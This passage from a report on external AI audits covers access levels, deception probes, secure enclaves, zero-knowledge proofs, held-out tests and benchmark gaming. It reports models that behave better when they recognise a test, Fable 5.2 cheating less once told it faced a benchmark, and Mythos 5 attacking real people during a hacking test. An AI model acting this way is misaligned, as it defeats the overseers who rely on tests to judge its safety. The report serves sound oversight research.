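These trade-offs vary between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a 2,000-parameter probe, text alone gave a score of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. For Mistral, more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

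The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing about a dangerous subject, picked a wrong answer to a question about weapons, or misdescribed their own character. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong answers about weapons, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Probes given the text and word probabilities but no hidden layers did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.56, perhaps because the probes with full access had learned features of the hidden layers specific to one kind of lie. Probes given only the text did worse than either. More access did help in some cases, raising the score for Qwen's denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87.

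An auditor looking for deception in a new model won't know in advance what form the deception will take, so 0.67 is probably a better guide for her than 0.99.

All three audits were simulations, and two used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data. The lie test used real language models, but every lie in its training data came from a model instructed to deceive. None of the audits measured a dangerous ability such as hacking. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe, but an evaluator who tests an AI agent on long tasks also needs computing power to run the agent. A better probe might also get more out of the same resources. The exact exchange rates between access, data and computing power are therefore a poor basis for regulation. It is easier to trust the more general finding that the right mix of resources depends on what the auditor wants to know, because the results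 differed so much between tasks, for understandable reasons.

### The case for going deeper

The dispute over black-box testing is older than these measurements. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, took a position between the two. They argued that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, works regardless of the model's internals, and carries fewer risks than deeper access, but they left open when an auditor needs more.

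Casper and colleagues based their case on a survey of techniques, which shows what deeper access makes possible but not how often it changes an audit's conclusion. Goyal and colleagues summarise later evidence, which is mixed. In a 2025 auditing game, a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to black-box queries did not. Another study found that deception probes with access to a model's internals only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

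Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, published with the auditing institute AVERI in May 2026, gives a newer reason for deeper access: models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, while inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access cannot make these edits.

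Reading the reasoning isn't always enough either. In tests of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found written signs of this awareness in 0.8 per cent of cases, but the model's activations pointed to unwritten awareness in 6.5 per cent.

Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have at least access to the model's raw reasoning, its activations, and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as the ability to fine-tune it. If a developer can suppress a model's internal signals that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent control. It also proposes that they get the same kinds of access as the developer's own staff, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

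Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from these rules, but the experiments support much of its argument. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, an evaluator needs a way to change that suspicion and see what happens. The case for using activations as a lie detector is weaker, because the probes of Goyal and colleagues did badly on unfamiliar lies.

### What developers fear

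Developers object that access could expose trade secrets and personal or sensitive information. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and activations and gradients might help someone reconstruct some of its weights. An evaluator could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, for example to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry technical know-how between them. Developers also have to find staff to supervise evaluators, and a long evaluation may disrupt a release schedule.

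Some of these risks exist even without auditors. Goyal and colleagues note that people with ordinary query access have extracted models' training data, worked out some of the models' hidden characteristics and trained other models on their outputs. Casper and colleagues write that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

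The danger also depends on how the developer gives access. An auditor can run white-box tests through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises without taking a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such safeguards can probably deal with the main risks, though they say some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow for large models. The secrecy objection applies most strongly to handing over weights and least to giving evaluators more time, which takes up the developer's staff hours but reveals little that the evaluators could not already see.

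### Who has the means to evaluate

Even generous access is of little use to evaluators who can't run the tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the power to design an evaluation from control over the computers, data, funding and model access it needs. They applied this distinction to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

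Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Australia ran models in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office in one each. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs, so national wealth alone does not explain which participants ran models.

In early 2025 Kenya's institute judged model responses in Kiswahili. In the next exercise, that July, it also designed ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Automated scorers in that exercise disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model, and disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice such errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring. It is unclear from the published records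 whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run models, and the records may leave out some of what participants did.

Among the African projects, teams that designed an evaluation without controlling its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation, and a South African team studied the sentiment of tweets with university computers and paid cloud services. Independent evaluation can therefore be inexpensive when evaluators work with models they can run themselves. Neither project tested a closed frontier model, for which the developer's permission may be harder to get than the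 computing power.

Several other teams relied on free credits from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. When these credits run out, researchers have to apply again. A team that depends on them may be unable to test the next model, or may hesitate to publish something that offends the provider. None of the five African projects that compared models' abilities reports having access to a closed model before release, so their findings could come only after the developer had decided to release it.

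## Handing over evaluation data without giving away secrets

Developers resist giving evaluators deeper access because it could expose their trade secrets. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that learns them can train its next model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the scores then mean little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for giving evaluators more access protect only the developer's secrets. They call protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy".

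### What each side hides and needs

Suppose the developer wants to hide a set of facts H₁ and needs to learn N₁, while the evaluator wants to hide H₂ and needs to learn N₂. Bucknall and colleagues call it a privacy problem when one side needs to learn something the other wants to hide, so that N₂ overlaps with H₁ or N₁ overlaps with H₂. If both pairs overlap, the problem is mutual.

| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
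|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, design, training methods and data, details of safeguards, sometimes the exact version in use | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and keeps what she sees secure |
| Evaluator | Test questions, scoring methods, dangerous material in the test | The exact version under test, a version without safeguards, training data, the model's internals |

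The developer wants to be sure that nobody is misusing the model, and the easiest way to check is to watch what the evaluator types. This reveals the test questions, even though the developer doesn't need the questions themselves.

Evaluators usually reach a closed model through an interface that the developer runs and could log. Some developers offer certain customers a service that keeps no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Evaluators also have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary, because the developer can withdraw. A badly written legal duty could reverse that imbalance and put the model's security at risk.

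Hiding the test from the developer can make an evaluation worse. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit, and keep their independence, by learning more about the model. They accept that evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

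### Contracts, data rooms and redacted reports

Most of the ordinary methods come from other industries. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, document rooms on the developer's premises, escorts, accounts that expire, and logs of every file an evaluator opens. These methods differ in who controls the record.

| Method | How it protects secrets | Who controls the record |
|---|---|---|
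| Confidentiality agreement | The evaluator receives the material and promises not to pass it on | The evaluator has a copy, but the contract limits what she can publish |
| Data room | The evaluator reads documents but can't take them away | The developer, which can also see what she read |
| Work on the developer's premises | The evaluator uses the developer's computers under supervision | The developer, apart from any notes she may take out |
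| Redacted report | The developer removes secrets before others read the evaluator's report | The developer and the evaluator have the full text; other readers have what is left |
| Trusted intermediary | A neutral body sees both the model and the test, and tells each side only what it needs | The intermediary |

A confidentiality agreement best equips the evaluator to defend her findings, because she can return to the evidence if someone disputes them. It is also the riskiest option for the developer, which can sue over a leak but can't undo it. Data rooms and on-site work reduce that risk, but the evaluator then needs the developer's cooperation to see the evidence again.

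The outside review of the Hugging Face break-in combined several of these methods. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. This right is much broader than a right to redact trade secrets, because almost everything the researchers learned there was non-public.

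Readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether the missing text was a trade secret or merely embarrassing to the developer, but a regulator with the full text could. The regulator could also serve as the trusted intermediary, although Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up control to any such body.

All these methods require the evaluator to be trusted with the developer's secrets and the developer to be trusted to supply the right model and complete files. Two technical methods use hardware or mathematics to replace part of that trust.

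### Running the test in a sealed computer

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't look inside. Its chip also holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and can use it to sign a statement of which software the enclave has loaded. This signed statement is called an attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a model hidden from the auditor on questions hidden from the developer. The method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. The audit has five steps.

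1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the code that will run them.
2. An enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. Its chip signs an attestation, which the developer and the auditor both check.
3. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
4. The enclave runs the test and calculates one overall result.
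5. The chip signs the hashes of the model and the test together with the result, and the enclave publishes them in a public log.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which they compressed to fit into an Amazon enclave that has no graphics processor (GPU). They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

| | Enclave | Similar processor, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
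|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. A test that produced a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave was only about 10 per cent slower than a similar processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues think that using GPUs with enclave support would probably cost about five times as much as ordinary use. But in 2025 they reported that such enclaves could not span several GPUs, which the largest models require.

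Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. The parties could repeat the test on hardware from different makers and choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because a single broken enclave could reveal the model or the test.

### Proving a score without showing the model

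A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as a hash, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model and proves that those weights produced the answers.

Checking such a proof is much quicker than repeating the calculation. The developer encodes the calculation's steps as polynomials, which satisfy certain equations only if every step was correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the check uses a random point from q possible ones, a false polynomial will pass with a probability of at most d/q. With a degree of one million and 2⁶⁴ possible points, that is about one in 18 trillion. Real systems are more elaborate but rely on the same idea.

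South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test scores. The developer proves that the model produced each of its answers to a public test and bundles the proofs with the hash of the weights. Anyone can then check the score. The developer can add a further proof that reveals the score but not the individual answers.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to training. The developer commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask the developer to calculate something about the data or weights, such as whether the data contain images resembling a copyright holder's work, and to prove the answer. That audit cost $108 for a small image classifier. A rough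 check of whether a film recommender was suppressing an item cost $0.42. Finding out how its recommendations would change with different inputs or settings cost $8,456, because it required proving the training twice.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that in both systems the developer sees the whole audit. The proofs protect the model but not the test, so they suit public tests better than secret ones. The system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also reveals the model's architecture.

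Zero-knowledge proofs used to require too much computation for large language models. As late as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described them as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which handles a 400-billion-parameter model. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that proves every token of a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model.

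| System | Largest language model | Measured proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

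The systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the single token that follows a 1,024-token passage. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that its overhead is still large, at 70 to 95 times ordinary use. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

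At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving one answer of that length to each of 200 questions would take five hours on one GPU and cost about $13, which is cheap for a regulator. But Solberg's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens, and an AI agent working on a hacking task can produce far more. Someone would also have to prove that the grading was done correctly, which is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder if grading involves running code that the model wrote.

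Both systems prove results for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary decimal arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A proved score is therefore a good guide to the original model, but it strictly applies only to the whole-number version. The developer would have to sell that version for the proof to cover the model customers use.

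A faster method is to check only a random sample of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to all the steps of a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. But the sample can miss a small deviation, and each proof reveals some of the weights.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that must not depend on trusted hardware, and sampling for high-traffic services. An enclave is better if the parties trust the hardware and the auditor wants to keep her questions secret.

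### Is the model on sale the one that was tested?

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and then sell a more capable or cheaper one. To see how a regulator might detect this, suppose that Larch, the invented model from earlier, has gone through an enclave test. The public log shows the model's hash as 7F3A, the test's hash as 91C2, and the score. (Real hashes are much longer.)

After release, a regulator's employee opens an ordinary customer account and sends Larch a prompt containing a new random number, so that the developer can't reply with a stored answer. The service also runs in an enclave, and the answer comes with an attestation linking it and the prompt to the model with hash 7F3A. She finds that hash in the log, so she knows the answer came from the tested model. A smaller substitute would have had a different hash. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave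 compares the hashes itself and shuts down if they don't match.

The regulator can do something similar with zero-knowledge proofs. South and colleagues suggest that the developer answer customers immediately, keep a small record of each answer, and produce a proof only if someone challenges it. If the developer used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of answers and the regulator challenged 60 answers at random, the regulator would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one from the cheaper model. However, a later proof shows only that the tested model could have given the answer, so the developer would pass the challenge if the cheaper model had given the same one.

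A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. The auditor's most revealing test of Larch used a version without refusals, which has different weights from the version on sale and so a different hash. The regulator would need evidence that the developer made one from the other. Schnabl and colleagues provide such evidence by having an enclave compress a model and sign the hashes of both versions, and they say the same step could cover fine-tuning. Routine updates also change the hash, even if they fix only a minor fault, so the regulator needs a rule for which changes require a new test.

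### Bad tests and changed software

South and colleagues write that a proof or attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An enclave would still have signed Larch's first score of 35 per cent, which was misleading because of the broken tasks and the refusals. Because the enclave releases only the overall result, the auditor could not have found the problem in the transcripts afterwards. She would have had to write code in advance to count refusals and detect broken tasks.

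A matching hash also doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. Cars on the road and in the laboratory had the same software, so their hashes would have matched.

A hash of a model's weights also doesn't cover the software around the model. A developer can change the system prompt, remove a safety filter or give the model new tools without changing the weights. This matters most for AI agents. An auditor could not have used a hash of the weights to check the internet restrictions that failed before the Hugging Face break-in.

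*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes committing to hidden prompts and the rules for choosing each word, as well as to the weights. This would expose a changed system prompt, but the first version doesn't cover separate safety filters or whether what outside tools report is true. It also checks only a sample of the work, so at the default settings a developer could skip almost half of the computation for every answer and still pass. The design is at an early stage, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took seven and a half minutes.

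These methods cover only the models that a developer submits and the services it connects to them. A regulator would need an inspection, a reporting duty or a whistleblower to learn of an untested model that a company uses only internally.

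## Test questions the developer cannot see

An enclave can hide test questions from a developer only if they are unpublished, and many widely used AI tests are public. Even a developer that avoids contamination, the leak of test material into training data, may keep adjusting a model until it does well on the public questions. Some outside evaluators therefore use held-out tests, whose questions they keep from developers.

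### How a public test lost its value

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from real bugs in open-source software. A model has to fix the code without seeing the tests that will grade its fix. Developers routinely reported their scores when they released new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and urged other developers to do the same, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

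One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three sometimes reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem, and Google's model once did so when given only the problem's identification code. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The checks for one of them required an option called "edit_only", which the problem never mentioned. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's later release notes.

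The test also contained errors. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, which is 16 per cent of the whole test. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so any further progress might have come largely from memorisation.

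### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024 and kept almost entirely private to avoid contamination. The following month, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved just over 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Fortune (2025) later reported that OpenAI had paid for the test, and that its contract had kept Epoch from disclosing this until the day OpenAI presented o3.

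Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material.

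OpenAI had run the o3 test itself. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems. Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it had not trained on the problems, though none of this shows that it had.

The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the planned safeguard was too weak because OpenAI would still receive the questions in the held-out set. A developer with the questions could, for instance, pay mathematicians to solve them. Romer said a proper check would use problems nobody at the company had seen. Epoch AI later met this objection for part of Tier 4, its hardest level. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see and the results of a later OpenAI model.

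| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| OpenAI had the question and the solution | 237 | 28 |
| OpenAI had only the question | 53 | 0 |
| OpenAI had neither | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solution | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the other problems | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, its model should have done better on those problems than on the held-out ones. On Tier 4 it did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro had also done worse, scoring 18 per cent on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 50 per cent on the held-out ones, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier.

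On Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems the developer could see, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the gap would have to reach about 15 points before a standard test could distinguish it from luck, so a real advantage of 10 points would usually go undetected. A held-out set therefore has to be fairly large, as well as secret, to reveal contamination.

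Keeping a question secret also doesn't help if its answer is already public. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work, and the problem's author had not known about the paper. Evaluators also have to keep their questions out of developers' logs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that, for data security, Epoch tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through a separate hosting company. This is possible only with a model whose weights are public.

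### How scores wear out a hidden test

Every score an evaluator reports reveals something about the answers, even if the developer never sees the questions. Suppose a regulator's test has 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a request is safe to answer, and a model must get 70 right to pass. A developer that knows nothing about the questions submits 100 sets of random answers and learns the exact score of each.

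The developer discards every set that scored 50 or less. About 46 sets remain, and they average just over 54 correct answers because only the lucky ones were kept. For each question, the developer then chooses the answer that most of the remaining sets give. The combined set will average about 72 correct answers, so it will probably pass. On new questions it would still get about 50 right.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this attack on machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a hidden test. It proposes a scoring method that resists the attack. The organiser announces a new score only if an entry beats the best score announced so far by more than a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. The organiser also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of 5 points, six entries might produce these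 replies.

| Entry | Score on the hidden test | Reply under ordinary scoring | Reply under the Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| 3 | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| 4 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
| 5 | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| 6 | 63 | 63 | 65 |

Under the Ladder, the developer can't tell whether its second entry was better than its third. The attack needs to combine dozens of lucky sets of answers, but in a run of 100 random sets, only about five will beat every earlier set, even if the Ladder requires no minimum margin of improvement.

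To measure the protection, let n be the number of hidden questions and k the number of entries. An entry's true score is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The error is the largest gap, at any point, between the announced best score and the best true score so far. If a developer chose all its entries before seeing any scores, the error of ordinary scoring would grow only as √(log k/n). The error grows much faster when each entry can depend on earlier scores.

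| Scoring | Error, ignoring constants | Effect of going from 10 entries to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | At least √(k/n) under the attack | 10 times larger |
| Ladder | At most (log k/n)^(1/3) | About 1.4 times larger |

Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n). The Ladder's guaranteed error is somewhat larger, and halving it takes about eight times as many questions. But the guarantee holds however cleverly the developer chooses its entries, and the method seems to do little harm to ordinary participants. When Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 entries from a real competition, the rankings hardly changed.

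A participant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A regulator that used the Ladder would need to treat a company, its subsidiaries and perhaps its close partners as one participant.

The Ladder limits what a developer can learn from scores, but AI evaluators often give developers much more than a score. A transcript of a dangerous failure helps the developer fix the fault but also reveals the question. Kaggle, which runs data science competitions, partly avoids this conflict by dividing its hidden test in two. Teams see their scores on one part during the competition, and Kaggle uses the other part for the final ranking. An AI evaluator could likewise use one set of questions for feedback and another for the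 verdict.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Repeated testing can improve a developer's chance of passing even if the developer learns nothing about the questions. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer tries ten independent variants, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Variants of one model tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure would usually be lower, but still above 5 per cent.

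An evaluator who knows about all ten attempts can make the test strict enough that an unsafe variant has only a 0.5 per cent chance of passing, which keeps the chance that at least one of ten passes to about 5 per cent. Alternatively, the evaluator can test the winning variant again on new questions. This works even if the developer conceals how many variants it tried, as long as it gets only one attempt at the new questions.

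*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models. The operators let some developers test several variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. In the example above, 27 independent attempts would give an unsafe model a 75 per cent chance of passing at least once. Keeping the questions secret would not have solved the problem, because users wrote their own and the developers already could not know them in advance.

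### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise a test even when the questions have been kept secret, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. An artificial setting or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave may be enough to reveal that a new question is a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. However, a model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would anywhere else.

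Anthropic's own, stricter measure for the same model counts transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggests both that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The share was 43 per cent, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need that information to decide how far to trust the test.

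*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found this awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how models behave when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating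 rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is hard to attribute to chance.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite problem in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study of six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

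A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and an outside evaluator can't assume which. She can run the same hidden test with and without a sentence saying that it is a test, as peralice did, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. To find out which version is closer to real use, she needs records of real use, which the developer usually holds.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that regulators should be wary if a developer dismisses a bad result because the model thought the situation wasn't real. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently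 attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Who checks a hidden test

Secrecy makes mistakes in a test harder to find. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the new version, released in June, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Errors had affected 42 per cent of the problems in a test that people had been citing for a year and a half.

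Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected test, but their ranking stayed much the same. A regulator using the faulty version could still have compared models with little trouble, but if it required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50 per cent, it might have missed a model that should have exceeded that threshold.

Public tests contain serious errors too. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. But any competent group could have checked the public tasks and disputed OpenAI's conclusions. Only Epoch could check every FrontierMath solution, and only OpenAI had special access to most of them. A developer whose model fails a hidden test can reasonably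 ask how anyone knows the test is right, as can the public when a model passes.

Evaluators can publish a few sample questions. Epoch has released twelve FrontierMath problems, along with records of models' attempts at them. Readers can judge from these what the test demands, but not whether the other 326 problems are correct. Epoch found a wording mistake even in one of the samples, after several models had correctly answered the question as written.

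Publishing old questions once a new set has replaced them would let outsiders check past verdicts more fully, though too late to change the release decisions that relied on them. The evaluator would have to keep writing new questions of similar difficulty, and developers could learn the evaluator's style from the old ones. OpenAI suggests protecting published tests with passwords and adding distinctive strings of text that developers can use to filter the tests out of their training data, though the strings work only if developers filter for them.

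Independent reviewers could check a live test under a promise of confidentiality. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives an idea of the effort involved. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers then reviewed each of those. The engineers judged 249 to be broken, while AI agents under human supervision found 200. AI can therefore do much of the searching, but the two methods disagreed often enough that a regulator would still want people to make the final judgement. Each additional reviewer could also leak the questions.

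For some abilities, an evaluator does not need a secret answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step. Anyone can read the questions and verify the answers, and at first there were no solutions for a model to memorise. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent with a budget of $300 per problem.

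This kind of test also becomes less useful as people publish solutions. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI checks for contamination by comparing the date of each solution with the model's training cutoff, and at that time no model it had tested was recent enough to have learned a solution from its training data. The method also requires answers that a computer can check. This is possible for a proof and often for a hacking task, but much harder for a test of whether a model gives dangerous biological advice or manipulates its users.

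## Turning test results into a decision to approve or refuse

Even a secret test with no faulty questions gives a regulator only a score or a list of failures. To reach a verdict, she must also weigh the risk of approving a dangerous model (a false approval) against the risk of refusing a safe one (a false refusal). With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter approval rule produces fewer false approvals but more false refusals.

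### The cost of each error

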